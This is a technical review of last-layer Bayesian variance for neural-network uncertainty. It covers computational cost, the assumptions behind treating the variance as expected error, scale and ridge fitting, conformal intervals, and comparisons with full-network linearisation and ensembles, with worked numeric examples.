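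One backward pass through a network that predicts energies gives the forces on all the atoms. The variance of a force is harder to compute because it depends on how each feature changes when an atom moves. A backward pass differentiates one output at a time, so the closed form needs one backward pass for each of the D features. Forward-mode differentiation needs one pass per coordinate, or 126 passes for a 42-atom peptide and 900 for 300 atoms of an ionic liquid.

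*How to Train a Shallow Ensemble* recommends sampling a few final layers to avoid this computation. Each sampled layer needs one backward pass, so 32 layers take a sixteenth of the work of a closed form with 512 features. That is still far more than the single pass needed for ordinary forces. The software used in the paper saves more time by computing force uncertainties only for the simulation steps it records.

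That saving isn't available when training a shallow ensemble on the force likelihood, because the loss is calculated from the variance at every step. With 32 final layers, each epoch on the ionic liquid took about 3, 7 or 17 times as long as with a single network, depending on the architecture. Training time should approach 32 times that of a single network only when the single network already uses the GPU fully.

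### A robot policy where the ensemble was cheaper

Bigi and colleagues describe the compute needed for fitting as negligible because training usually takes hundreds or thousands of passes over the data. This argument is weaker for a large pretrained network that is only briefly fine-tuned.

In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned SmolVLA, a network with 550 million parameters that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They added new demonstrations in each round of fine-tuning. Fitting a diagonal Laplace approximation to the last layer took about 5 hours per round on one GPU, while fine-tuning a second network for an ensemble took 30 minutes per round on the same hardware. The second network also needed an initial training run of 30,000 steps, or nearly 4 hours at the same speed,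 but the ensemble still took less total time from the first round onward.

The Laplace fit took 5 hours partly because it went through every frame of the training episodes, while the fine-tuning run processed only 128,000 examples. But a diagonal approximation needs very little arithmetic beyond that pass, so inefficient software may also account for some of the time.

A different variance computed from the same policy's features took far less computation. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße et al., 2026) used a Gaussian process in which the covariance between two inputs depends on the distance between their features rather than their dot product. Fitting it takes one pass over at most about 10,000 training observations and one matrix factorisation. This was up to 44 times faster per round than setting up a two-network ensemble, and computing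 the uncertainty was up to 50 times faster. The fastest version uses features from the part of the network that processes images and text, so it doesn't have to generate any movements. The matrix already has 100 million entries with 10,000 observations, so using the whole training set would take much more memory and computation.

Ensembles can also be sped up. SmolVLA builds each movement in ten steps, which take 170 milliseconds in total. Römer and colleagues let one network generate the movement and ran the second only on some of the intermediate results. This added 89 milliseconds in their standard setting and 32 in the fastest one, with a small loss in failure detection. Two networks therefore took 1.2 to 1.5 times as long as one, rather than the 2 times the formula gives. Four networks took 2.5 times as long as one.

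### When a method is not available

Computing the last-layer variance requires the training inputs, which the developers of a pretrained network often do not release. Developers could solve this problem by publishing the matrix FᵀF along with the weights, which would add 17 MB to the download for ResNet-50 with a single output. Users could compute the matrix from other data, but the variance would then measure how unusual an input is compared with those data. The method also requires the network's features, which an online service may not return along with its predictions.

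Any change to the body, such as fine-tuning, changes the features, so users have to recompute the matrix. If the body stays frozen, they can add new examples to the running total.

MC dropout doesn't need the training data after training, but its Bayesian justification applies only to networks trained with dropout. Many networks have no dropout layers, so their owners would have to retrain them. An ensemble needs the training data and the computing time to train more networks, unless several trained versions already exist.

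Römer and colleagues also tested an option for when none of these is available. They made the second network by adding random noise to the weights of the first, which required no further training and added 29 milliseconds per movement. It detected failures almost as well as the two-network version that needed the least computation. However, they had to tune the amount of noise, and too much made detection worse than chance.

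## When the variance can stand for prediction error

The last-layer variance takes little compute, but it is useful only if it is large where the errors are large. It measures how loosely the training data determine the final layer's weights. Treating it as an expected squared error requires several more assumptions, most of which real networks violate to some degree.

### From uncertain weights to expected errors

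Suppose each outcome really is fᵀw* plus noise, for some true weights w*. Write ε for the noise in the training outcomes, w₀ for the trained final weights and A for FᵀF + ς²I. If training has fully minimised the squared error plus the ridge penalty, then w₀ = A⁻¹Fᵀ(Fw* + ε), and the error of a prediction is

fᵀw₀ − fᵀw* = fᵀA⁻¹Fᵀε − ς²fᵀA⁻¹w*.

The first term comes from noise in the training outcomes. The second is a bias from the penalty, which pulls the weights towards zero. If the noise is independent across examples with the same variance β, and the true weights vary as much as the ridge term implies, with variance β/ς², then the mean squares of the two terms are β fᵀA⁻¹FᵀFA⁻¹f and βς² fᵀA⁻²f. Their sum is the last-layer variance, β fᵀA⁻¹f.

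Fiedler and Lucia list similar assumptions and warn that these will not hold for arbitrary inputs outside the training range.

The calculation treats the features as fixed before anyone sees the outcomes, but the body learns its features from those same outcomes. In the extreme case, a body memorises the training set and outputs each training outcome as its single feature. The final weight is then 1 and every training error is zero, so the noise seems to have vanished, although errors on new inputs may be large. The features must also be adequate. If two inputs need different predictions but have the same features, no final layer can be right about both. (Uncertainty about the features themselves is a further omission.)

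The weights must be at a minimum of the loss. Suppose 100 training examples all have the single feature 1 and an average outcome of 1, with a negligible ridge term. The raw variance is 0.01 and the best weight is 1. If training stops when the weight is 0.7, the prediction has an extra squared error of 0.09, but the raw variance is still 0.01. Solving for the final weights exactly would remove this error, but it would also change the network's predictions. Changing the ridge term may not reliably compensate for early stopping. Bigi and colleagues found that the best ridge term was less consistently related to early stopping than to weight decay.

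The calculation uses only averages of squares, so it does not require a Gaussian distribution. The Gaussian assumption matters when a user turns the variance into an interval or a log-likelihood. For example, if the errors follow Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, 1.4% of them exceed three standard deviations, compared with 0.3% for a Gaussian. For classifiers, the Gaussian over the weights is also an approximation. If a classifier gets 100 similar training inputs right, the data are strong evidence against a low logit for that class but hardly any evidence against a very high one, so the true distribution over the weights is lopsided.

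### Repeated and correlated examples

If the training set contains only one feature vector f, repeated n times, the raw variance for that input is

|f|² / (n|f|² + ς²),

which is roughly 1/n once n is large. With |f|² = 1 and ς² = 1, it is 0.5 for one example, 0.09 for ten and 0.0099 for a hundred.

This decline is correct if the examples are separate measurements with independent noise, because their average gets closer to the true value, but not if they are copies of one measurement. If that measurement is off by 1, a hundred copies train the network toward the same wrong value, and the squared error stays close to 1 while the raw variance falls to 0.0099. Correlated noise causes a milder version of the problem. If the noise in any two of n measurements has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is β[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n], which never falls below ρβ. With ρ = 0.2 and n = 100, it is 0.208β,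 about 21 times what the formula for independent noise gives. Consecutive frames of a video or a molecular simulation are likely to have correlated errors.

Duplicating every training example does little harm, because all the raw variances roughly halve and the fitted scale factor doubles. Uneven duplication does more harm, such as when the training set has a thousand near-identical structures from one simulation and ten from another. Adding more examples, even independent ones, reduces only the error in estimating the weights, not the noise in a new outcome or any error from a model that cannot represent the true function.

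### The formula contains no outcomes

For one training example, the loss is ½(y − fᵀw)². Its slope with respect to the weights, −(y − fᵀw)f, depends on the outcome y, but its curvature, ffᵀ, does not. Adding up the curvatures gives FᵀF, so with the body and the ridge term fixed, changing the outcomes does not change the raw variance of any input. It can change the scale factor, but that multiplies every variance equally. The ratio between two inputs' variances therefore depends only on the features, even if the network fits well near one input and very badly near the other.

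For example, we can fit a straight line to the parabola y = x² using the features 1 and x, with 100 training examples at each of three points and a negligible ridge term. The best fit is the horizontal line y = ⅔.

| x | Outcome | Prediction | Squared error | Raw variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.0083 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.0033 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.0083 |

The variance is two and a half times as large at the ends as in the middle, even though the squared error at the ends is only a quarter of that in the middle. The variance therefore ranks the points in the wrong order, and rescaling it can't correct that. A hundred times as much data would divide every variance by 100 and leave the errors unchanged. If the outcomes were 10, −18 and 10 instead, the best line and the raw variances would be the same, but the errors would be 28 times as large.

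A deep network would normally learn a feature like x² here and fit the curve, so in practice the outcomes do influence the variance through the features the body learns. This gives the least protection against a misleading variance when the body is too small, too strongly regularised or only partly trained.

*Position* (2025) argues more generally that bias is as central to epistemic uncertainty as variance, and that regularisation can badly distort uncertainty estimates even when the model could represent the true function. The last-layer variance has this weakness too, because it includes the bias from the ridge penalty only at the size the prior implies. For example, suppose one weight has a true value of 10, there are ten training examples with feature 1, and β = ς² = 1, which implies that weights are typically about 1 in size. The formula gives a variance of 0.09, but the expected squared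 error is 0.91, ten times as much, nearly all of it because the penalty pulls the weight towards zero.

Hoarau discusses the same argument for classifiers and considers it compatible with the test described earlier, which only compares averages over inputs that receive the same predictions. Oddly, if a two-class model passes this test, the spread of its predictions adds no information about the outcome beyond the mean probability.

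### Fitting the scale factor

The scale factor α² is where the errors enter directly. Write v for the raw variance of a held-out input and e for the error of its prediction. The average Gaussian negative log-likelihood is, up to a constant, the average of

½ [ e²/(α²v) + log α² + log v ].

Setting the derivative with respect to α² to zero gives the best α², which is the average of e²/v over the held-out inputs.

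| Raw variance | Error | Squared error ÷ raw variance | Scaled variance | Scaled standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.023 | 0.15 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.023 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 2 | 1.17 | 1.08 |

The average of 1, 4 and 2 gives α² = 2.33. After scaling, the ratios of squared error to variance average 1, but the average variance (0.40) is still a little higher than the average squared error (0.35). Dividing the total squared error by the total raw variance would instead give α² = 2.02 and make the two averages equal.

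Researchers also use other criteria. Bigi and colleagues mostly chose the constants that best matched the average variance to the mean squared error within groups of 100 validation inputs, but minimised the negative log-likelihood for their standard benchmarks. Wilson and colleagues minimised the calibration error on validation data for regression, and chose the scale for classifiers by the log-likelihood of 2,000 images set aside from the test set.

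The data for this step must be separate from the training data, because a network's errors on its training data are usually smaller than its errors on new data. Bigi and colleagues used the same validation set to choose which version of the network to keep, which could make α² slightly too low.

The average of e²/v is also sensitive to inputs whose raw variance is far too small. Adding a fourth input with a raw variance of 0.0001 and an error of 0.1 would raise α² from 2.33 to about 27, and the rescaled variances of the other inputs would rise by the same factor. Without such outliers, a modest held-out set is enough to estimate α². If the errors are Gaussian and the raw variances are right apart from their scale, the standard error of α² is about 14% of its value with 100 inputs and 4.5% with 1,000.

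A fitted α² makes the variances the right size on average for data like the held-out set, but it does not make them right for each input. In the earlier example of easy and hard inputs, the constant variance of 5 had the right average size, and its 95% intervals contained 93% of the outcomes overall but only 86% for the hard inputs. If the held-out data contain labelled groups, such as different chemical elements, checking the average of e²/v within each group can reveal this problem.

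### The ridge term and weak directions

Each direction adds cₖ²/(λₖ + ς²) to an input's raw variance, where cₖ is the input's component along that direction and λₖ is the direction's eigenvalue. The ridge term ς² therefore matters most where λₖ is small.

One way to choose the ridge term is to maximise the marginal likelihood, the probability that the model assigns to the training outcomes after averaging over all final-layer weights that the prior allows. For N training examples, minus twice its logarithm is

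(|y − Fw₀|² + ς²|w₀|²)/β + Σₖ log(1 + λₖ/ς²) + N log 2πβ,

where w₀ minimises the expression in the first brackets. Lowering ς² improves the fit and so reduces the first term, but it raises the second, which penalises flexibility. The best value balances the two without using validation data.

This balance depends only on directions in which the training features have a component. A direction with an eigenvalue of zero contributes log 1 = 0 to the sum, and w₀ has no component along it. The variance along that direction is still proportional to 1/ς², so maximizing the marginal likelihood sets this variance even though the training data provide no evidence about it. In the earlier three-point example, Fiedler and Lucia found that the marginal likelihood was almost flat around its optimum, and that the optimal value gave overconfident predictions. Their remedy, using validation data, can help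 only if some of those data have components along the weak directions.

Trained networks have many such directions. Wilson and colleagues computed the singular values of the final-layer feature matrix, whose squares are the eigenvalues of FᵀF, for several regression and image datasets. They consistently found many tiny values, and most lay between about a ten-millionth and a thousandth of the largest. They relate this to earlier findings that networks compress their training data into far fewer dimensions than the last layer has.

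The choice of ridge term can change which inputs rank as most uncertain. Suppose FᵀF has an eigenvalue of 1,000 in one direction and 0.00001 in another, and a new input has components of 1 and 0.01 along them. The strong direction contributes 0.001 to the raw variance for any ridge term up to 1. The weak direction contributes 10 with no ridge term, 0.01 with ς² = 0.01 and 0.0001 with ς² = 1, so its share of the total falls from nearly 100% to 9%.

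A small component along a weak direction may mean that the input is unusual, or it may be rounding error. Single-precision numbers have about seven significant digits, and forming FᵀF squares the singular values of F. A singular value 10⁻⁴ times the largest becomes an eigenvalue 10⁻⁸ times the largest, which is lost to rounding. Double precision or a larger ridge term avoids the worst errors.

Wilson and colleagues' sampler for final layers has no explicit ridge term, but the length of training plays a similar role. Each sampled layer starts with a random deviation. Along a direction with eigenvalue λ, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η removes a fraction ηλ of the deviation that remains, so a fraction (1 − ηλ)ᵀ of the original is left after T steps. With η = 0.001 and T = 1,000, hardly any of the deviation is left if λ = 10, but 99% is left if λ = 0.01. Training to full convergence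 in exact arithmetic would remove all variation wherever λ is above zero, so the variance in those directions depends on stopping early. Wilson and colleagues describe early stopping as treating the smallest singular values as zero. They suggest that it may improve the uncertainty estimates but leave the question to future work.

Weak directions can also help identify unfamiliar inputs. Fiedler and Lucia argue that the training features should leave some directions empty, because an unfamiliar input can then stand out by having a component in those directions. Training the whole network on the marginal likelihood encourages this through the log(1 + λₖ/ς²) terms. Fiedler and Lucia warn that features from ordinary training may work less well, but the spectra that Wilson and colleagues found suggest that ordinary training also often leaves many directions nearly empty.

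### Adding the noise back

A new outcome contains its own noise, so its expected squared distance from the prediction is β + βv. The formula α²v leaves out the first term, β. Suppose the noise variance is 1, half the inputs have a raw variance of 0.01 and the other half have 0.5. The correct total variances are 1.01 and 1.5. Fitting α² alone gives 52, which scales the raw variances to 0.52 and 26. The average negative log-likelihood is then 2.07, compared with 1.52 for the correct variances and 1.53 for a single constant variance.

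The formula of Bigi and colleagues has no separate noise term, and their benchmark results show signs of this omission. On the Wine, Protein and Power datasets, they report negative log-likelihoods of 1.02, 2.91 and 2.83. A constant variance equal to each network's mean squared error would have scored slightly better, at about 0.96, 2.85 and 2.79. The comparison is rough and slightly favours the constant, which is computed from the test errors, but a missing noise term would produce this pattern. The problem should be smaller for quantum-chemical energies, which come from deterministic calculations.

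The simplest fix is to predict s² + α²v and fit the constants s and α on held-out data. This leaves the network unchanged and requires no extra computation at prediction time, but it assumes the noise is the same for every input.

If the noise varies, the network can have a second output, or noise head, that predicts a noise variance h² for each input. *CLAPS* combines such a head with the last-layer variance. Its total variance is

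h² + fᵀ(I/γ + Σ fᵢfᵢᵀ/hᵢ²)⁻¹f,

where γ is the prior variance of the weights and the sum runs over the training examples. Dividing by hᵢ² gives noisy examples less influence, so 90 examples with a noise variance of 9 constrain the weights only as much as 10 similar examples with a variance of 1. The method chooses γ by the log-likelihood on part of the training set.

The noise head also makes the variance depend on the outcomes again, because it learns from the errors. In the parabola example, it could learn variances of 0.11, 0.44 and 0.11 at the three points, which is the correct order. These errors come from the model, not from noise, so a user who took the label literally would wrongly conclude that nothing could reduce them. *CLAPS* acknowledges that the head may reflect model error. A head trained along with the network also loses the advantage of being post hoc, though a small noise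 model can be fitted to held-out errors afterwards.

### Intervals with guaranteed coverage

Conformal prediction replaces the Gaussian assumption with a count of past errors. For 90% intervals, the version in *CLAPS* works as follows.

1. Set aside n calibration examples that played no part in training or in choosing the variance.
2. For each one, divide the size of the error by the predicted standard deviation to get a score.
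3. Sort the scores and take the one at position 0.9(n + 1), rounded up. Call it q.
4. For a new input, predict an interval that extends q standard deviations on each side of the prediction.

The proof assumes that the calibration examples and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The new score is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n + 1 scores, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than q, in which case the outcome lies inside the interval. With fewer than nine calibration examples, the position in step 3 exceeds n, so the interval must be infinitely wide.

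The raw last-layer variance can supply the standard deviations without a scale factor, because multiplying every variance by a constant changes q but not the intervals. The three held-out inputs from the scale-factor example have scores of 1, 2 and 1.41. Three examples are enough for 75% intervals, with q = 2. An input with a raw variance of 0.01 then gets an interval of ±0.2, and one with a raw variance of 0.5 gets ±1.41.

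The guarantee holds for any positive variance estimate that doesn't use the calibration data, even a useless one. A better estimate makes the intervals narrower or distributes their width more sensibly. The 90% is also an average over all inputs, and it can hide large differences between regions. (It no longer applies if the new data differ from the calibration data.)

*CLAPS* tests this on artificial data with ten input variables and three regions, two with equally low noise and one with high noise. One of the low-noise regions is rare in the training data but more common in the calibration and test data. The target is 90% coverage. The interval score combines the interval's width with a penalty for outcomes outside it, and lower is better. The last three methods in the table use the same trained network. "Leverage" is the traditional statistical name for the raw last-layer variance.

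| Width of the interval depends on | Coverage overall | Coverage in the sparse region | Width in the sparse region ÷ width in the dense quiet region | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (constant width) | 89.9% | 84.0% | 1.00 | 2.55 |
| Leverage only | 90.0% | 79.1% | 1.05 | 3.15 |
| Noise head only | 90.0% | 90.2% | 4.44 | 2.68 |
| Noise head and last-layer variance | 89.9% | 89.9% | 4.40 | 2.64 |

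All four methods reach the overall target, but two fall well short in the sparse region. The noise head accounts for nearly all of the widening of the intervals there. Since both quiet regions have the same noise, the noise head has presumably learned where the network itself makes errors. Adding the last-layer variance improves the interval score by just over 1%. The leverage-only method barely varies its widths, so its poor result may be partly due to how it uses the leverage.

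In a second artificial test, giving noisy training examples less influence made the interval score slightly worse, at 3.64 compared with 3.60 when all examples were weighted equally. Both versions did better than the noise head alone, which scored 3.67. In a third test, the last-layer term generally grew as training examples in one region became rarer, and so did its advantage over the noise head alone. With very few examples left, the network's features and noise estimates also became unreliable.

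On eight real datasets, *CLAPS* achieved 89.8% coverage. Its intervals were 1.3% narrower on average than those from the noise head alone, and its interval score was 1.1% better. Constant-width intervals scored 26% worse than the noise head's, and leverage-only intervals scored 29% worse. The last-layer variance helped most for the fifth of test inputs farthest from the training data in feature space, where it improved the interval score by 1.8% and raised coverage by half a percentage point with almost no change in width.

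## Whether uncertainty in the earlier layers can be ignored

The last-layer variance leaves out uncertainty about the features. Two papers at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) reach different conclusions about how much this matters. In *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features*, Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues argue that the last-layer variance is too small because it ignores the earlier layers, and propose a correction. Wilson and colleagues compare the last-layer variance with full-network linearisation and find no practical difference. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Wilson and colleagues fit a separate scale for each method.

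### Two kernels

Full-network linearisation replaces the network with its first-order expansion around the trained weights. Write g for the gradient of a prediction with respect to all the weights. A small change d in the weights then changes the prediction by about gᵀd. This is a linear regression with g in place of the features f, so the variance is

α² gᵀ(GᵀG + ς²I)⁻¹g,

where the rows of G are the gradients for the training inputs. For ResNet-50 with a single output, g is over 10,000 times as long as f.

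Both methods are equivalent to Gaussian processes, and they differ only in the kernel, the function that sets the covariance between two predictions before any data arrive. For the last layer, the kernel is the inner product of the two feature vectors, fᵀf′, which Wilson and colleagues call the conjugate kernel. For the full network, it is the inner product of the two gradients, gᵀg′, known as the neural tangent kernel (NTK). The final layer's part of g is f itself. If b stands for the part that belongs to the earlier layers, then

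gᵀg′ = fᵀf′ + bᵀb′.

The example network has one input x, two ReLU units, and final weights of 1 and 3. The first unit multiplies x by 1 and the second by −1, so the first responds to positive inputs and the second to negative ones. At x = 1 the features are (1, 0) and b is (1, 0). At x = −1 the features are (0, 1) and b is (0, −3), because the final weight of 3 triples any change in the second unit. The table gives the variances when the noise and every weight's prior each have variance 1.

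| Training data | Last layer, x = 1 | Last layer, x = −1 | Full network, x = 1 | Full network, x = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| One example at each input | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| 100 examples at each input | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |

With no data, the full network's uncertainty is five times as large at −1 as at 1, and multiplying the last-layer variances by a constant cannot reproduce that ratio. With 100 examples at each input, the full-network and last-layer estimates agree almost exactly.

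With the same prior and noise, making more weights uncertain never lowers the variance, so the raw last-layer variance is never above the full-network variance. Both sides can accept this, but they disagree about whether the last-layer variance is smaller by roughly the same factor for every input. If it is, fitting α² removes the difference.

### The argument from very wide networks

Bigi and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect a constant factor. In a very wide network with random weights, the two kernels follow a recursion from layer to layer. If the activation function is smooth and symmetric, such as tanh, each layer of weights adds about the same amount to the gradient kernel. A network with L hidden layers has L + 1 layers of weights, so

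gᵀg′ ≈ (L + 1) fᵀf′.

They then use a known result for very wide networks trained by gradient descent with a small step size. It gives the variance of a prediction over random initial weights, which is the variance that a deep ensemble estimates. The result contains both kernels, but if they are proportional, the constant cancels. With fully trained networks, this leaves

σ² [ fᵀf − fᵀFᵀ(FFᵀ)⁻¹Ff ],

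where σ² is the initial variance of the final weights. Adding a ridge term turns this into the usual last-layer formula. In this limit, the last-layer variance would therefore match an ensemble as well as full-network linearisation.

The approximation ignores terms in the cube of the inner product between two inputs, and these are not always small. For one very wide hidden layer and inputs of length 1, the ratio of the two kernels can be calculated exactly. With the error function as activation, the ratio rises from 2 for nearly perpendicular inputs to 2.23 for an input compared with itself, so a constant approximates it well. With ReLU, it rises from 1 to 2 over the same range. Bigi and colleagues' expansion does not cover ReLU, for which they refer to earlier work.

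The theory also assumes that training barely changes the kernels. Bigi and colleagues checked this in their own networks and found that the feature kernel changed little, and generally less than the gradient kernel. The assumption may not hold for networks whose features change a lot during training.

Another limitation is that the theory describes the wide limit, where a network has more features than training examples. Most real networks have far fewer features than examples, and if the training features span every direction, the bracket above is zero for every input. The ridge term, a small addition in the theory, is therefore essential for ordinary networks.

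When Bigi and colleagues widened a network with two hidden layers, its uncertainty estimates improved on a dataset of California house prices. Across their datasets, 50 or more neurons per layer consistently gave good results. These findings agree with the theory but do not test it directly, because they did not compare the last-layer variance with the variance from the full network.

### Marginal likelihoods of random networks

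Wilson and colleagues compare the kernels by their marginal likelihood, the probability that each Gaussian process assigns to the training outcomes. For N examples with kernel matrix K, prior variance γ and noise variance β, the negative log marginal likelihood is

½ [ rᵀ(γK + βI)⁻¹r + log det(γK + βI) + N log 2π ],

where r is the vector of outcomes minus the mean prediction. Lower is better. As before, the first term measures the fit and the second penalises flexibility.

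The theorem covers networks with random weights, a smooth activation function and nearly perpendicular inputs. The number of examples and the width of every layer grow to infinity in fixed ratios. The outcomes are standard normal, independent of the inputs and of each other. The best possible model treats each outcome as a separate draw with variance 1, which gives an average negative log-likelihood of ½(1 + log 2π), or about 1.42, per example.

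When each layer has many more units than there are examples, both kernels reach this optimum with a suitable prior. Different inputs then have nearly perpendicular features, so their predictions, like the outcomes, are almost independent.

When the examples greatly outnumber the features, only the gradient kernel can reach the optimum. A final layer with 100 features can fit at most 100 unrelated outcomes. The 10,000 weights between two earlier layers of 100 units can fit many more. As the assumed noise approaches zero, the last layer's negative log marginal likelihood grows without limit.

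This is the only regime in which Wilson and colleagues find the last layer at a disadvantage, and they acknowledge that it is common. ImageNet has about 625 training images for each ResNet-50 feature. But fitting pure noise is a strange test. Real outcomes depend on the inputs, and training shapes the features to predict those outcomes, so a final layer rarely has to fit thousands of numbers unrelated to the inputs.

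### The same comparison after training

Wilson and colleagues then trained small networks on artificial data, image datasets and standard regression datasets, and recalculated the marginal likelihood using the trained network's predictions as the mean. The last layer started out worse than the full network but ended up better. They conclude that its disadvantage may come from random initial weights rather than a basic limitation.

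This test provides weaker evidence than it appears to. After training, the residuals r are close to zero on the training data, so the first term is also close to zero and the second determines the result. The gradient kernel equals the feature kernel plus the contribution of the earlier layers, so with the same prior and noise its log-determinant can never be lower. Most of the tests used the same settings for both kernels, so the last layer was certain to score better once the residuals were small enough.

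For example, suppose there is one training point with no residual, γ = 1 and β = 0.001. If the feature kernel is 1 and the gradient kernel is 2, half the log-determinant is 0.0005 for the last layer and 0.35 for the full network, where lower is better. A kernel of zero, which would mean no epistemic uncertainty, gives −3.45, which is better than both. The result therefore does not show that the last layer gives better uncertainties on new inputs.

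Another theoretical result connects random and trained networks, but only for two-layer networks trained by gradient descent with small steps. For these networks, the eigenvalues of both kernels stay the same in the limit. Wilson and colleagues concede that their assumptions rule out a direct link to trained networks on realistic data.

### Scores on regression, images and text

The experiments are better evidence. Wilson and colleagues applied the sampler described earlier to the last layer's weights alone and to all the weights of the linearised network.

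The last layer had a lower NLL than the full network on seven of nine regression datasets and a higher NLL on the other two. Most differences were small compared with the variation between runs. On Concrete, a dataset of concrete strength, the NLL was −0.561 ± 0.223 for the last layer and −0.316 ± 0.501 for the full network. The clearest gap was on a dataset of songs, with 0.397 ± 0.016 for the last layer and 0.646 ± 0.056 for the full network, but that comparison used only three runs.

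In regression, the sampler changes the predictions as well as the variances, so these scores reflect both. On eight of the nine datasets, the method with the better negative log-likelihood also had the lower root-mean-square error. The results rule out a large advantage for the full network but do not show that the last layer's variances are better.

The table gives AUROCs for image classifiers. They measure how well the variance of the predicted class's probability separates correctly classified images from misclassified ones and from images of unfamiliar kinds.

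| Network and dataset | Errors, full network | Errors, last layer | Unfamiliar images, full network | Unfamiliar images, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.987 | 0.985 | 0.961 | 0.928 |
| LeNet, Fashion-MNIST | 0.879 | 0.881 | 0.946 | 0.887 |
| ResNet-9, MNIST | 0.988 | 0.988 | 0.981 | 0.983 |
| ResNet-9, Fashion-MNIST | 0.921 | 0.919 | 0.977 | 0.965 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 0.906 | 0.922 | 0.896 | 0.896 |
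| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 0.770 | 0.826 | 0.792 | 0.838 |
| ResNet-50, SVHN | 0.910 | 0.915 | 0.922 | 0.904 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.813 | 0.811 | 0.796 | 0.773 |

The full network has no general advantage at detecting errors. The largest gap is on CIFAR-100, where the last layer does better by 0.056. That gap shrinks to 0.014 when the score uses mutual information, an entropy-based measure of epistemic uncertainty, instead of variance.

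For unfamiliar images, however, the full network tended to do slightly better. It scored higher on six of the eight datasets when uncertainty was measured by variance, though the difference on CIFAR-10 was almost zero, and on seven of the eight when it was measured by mutual information. The average differences were only 1.2% and 1.8%. With one reported score per dataset, this pattern could be chance, but it weakens the claim that the two methods are equivalent for unfamiliar inputs.

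The language model test used GPT-2, fine-tuned to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Over five runs, the AUROC for detecting errors was 0.842 ± 0.015 for the full network and 0.823 ± 0.025 for the last layer. The difference is not statistically significant, but with only five runs, an advantage of about 0.05 for the full network cannot be ruled out. Still, the last layer came close to the full network's result with about 1,500 weights instead of 124 million.

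Both samplers are approximations. On the ResNet-50 classifiers, each ran for only two or three passes over the training data, and the two used different learning rates on three of the four datasets. Some of the differences, in either direction, may therefore reflect unfinished training. Wilson and colleagues point out that their sampler assumes noiseless outcomes and that a fuller comparison would also model the noise.

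They cite an earlier study, Brosse, Riquelme and colleagues (2020), *On Last-Layer Algorithms for Classification*, as showing that a last-layer approach performs comparably to a full Bayesian network. The study's stated conclusion is narrower. Brosse and colleagues first trained a representation and then estimated uncertainty on top of it in four ways:

- an ensemble of snapshots from ordinary stochastic gradient descent
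- an ensemble of snapshots from a version of gradient descent with added noise
- logistic regressions trained on bootstrap samples
- MC dropout

"On Last-Layer Algorithms for Classification: Decoupling Representation from Uncertainty Estimation" reports "limited value in adding multiple uncertainty layers" to a classifier. The four methods it compares greatly outperform a single ordinary network on difficult benchmarks such as ImageNet. This supports treating only one layer as uncertain. But all four methods keep the learned representation fixed, so the result provides little evidence about uncertainty in the representation itself.

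### Projecting the earlier gradients onto the features

Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues try to recover the full-network variance at the prediction cost of a last-layer method. Their method has four steps.

1. For each training input, compute the features f and the earlier layers' gradient b.
2. Find the matrix P that best predicts b from f by least squares.
3. Replace b with its prediction Pf, so that the kernel becomes fᵀ(I + PᵀP)f′.
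4. Compute the variance with this kernel. With prior variance 1 and noise variance β, it is

β fᵀ( FᵀF + β(I + PᵀP)⁻¹ )⁻¹ f.

The ordinary last-layer formula has βI in place of β(I + PᵀP)⁻¹, so the projection is equivalent to changing the prior covariance of the final weights from I to I + PᵀP. The new prior is at least as wide in every direction, so the projection cannot reduce the variance, as Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues prove.

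In the example with two ReLU units, b is exactly a linear function of f, with P = diag(1, −3). The new prior variances are 2 and 10, and the method exactly reproduces the full-network column of the table. In general the method is approximate, but it is provably exact on the training data if the last layer's features are independent and the gradient matrix G has no more independent directions than there are features.

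Their networks nearly meet part of this condition, since a few eigenvalues account for most of the gradient kernel. They acknowledge that the features may still miss the important directions. They also define the residual that would measure this mismatch, but they report only the eigenvalues in their experiments.

The earlier layers may have millions of weights, which makes b too long to store for every input. The method therefore multiplies each b by a random matrix that shortens it but roughly preserves inner products. A faster version also uses a random subset of the training data. Its error falls as one over the square root of the subset's size, and the bound on this error does not depend on the size of the full training set.

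### Where the projection helped

Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues compared the methods on five regression datasets with 20 random seeds each. The table gives the average NLL. The last column is from Bigi and colleagues, who used the ordinary last-layer variance but fitted both the scale factor and the ridge term on validation data.

| Dataset | Last layer | Last layer with projection | Ensemble | Last layer, Bigi and colleagues |
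|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 2.78 | 2.61 | 2.48 | – |
| Concrete | 3.39 | 3.10 | 3.15 | 3.09 |
| Energy | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| Power | 2.82 | 2.78 | 2.75 | 2.83 |
| Wine | 1.03 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.02 |

The projection improved the score on all five datasets. Using only 40% of the training data made almost no difference, with scores at most 0.03 worse. The Boston result is doubtful, however, because two tests disagree. The main comparison gives a score of 2.62 with 40% of the data, but a separate test of different subset sizes gives 2.79 with half the data or more, which is no better than the ordinary last layer.

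The gains were larger on the Wheel Bandit, an artificial test of exploration in which a program repeatedly chooses among five actions. The best action gives a high reward only in one region of the inputs, and the program has to try it there to learn this. For each action, the program draws a possible reward from the predicted distribution, then takes the action with the highest draw. If the predicted variance is too small, the program may never find the high reward.

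The score is the reward lost compared with the best choices, scaled so that random choices score 100. The projection reduced the score from 1.20 to 0.48 in the easiest version and from 55.8 to 21.8 in the hardest, where the rewarding region is smallest. A variational last layer scored 24.4 in the hardest version, according to its developers' paper.

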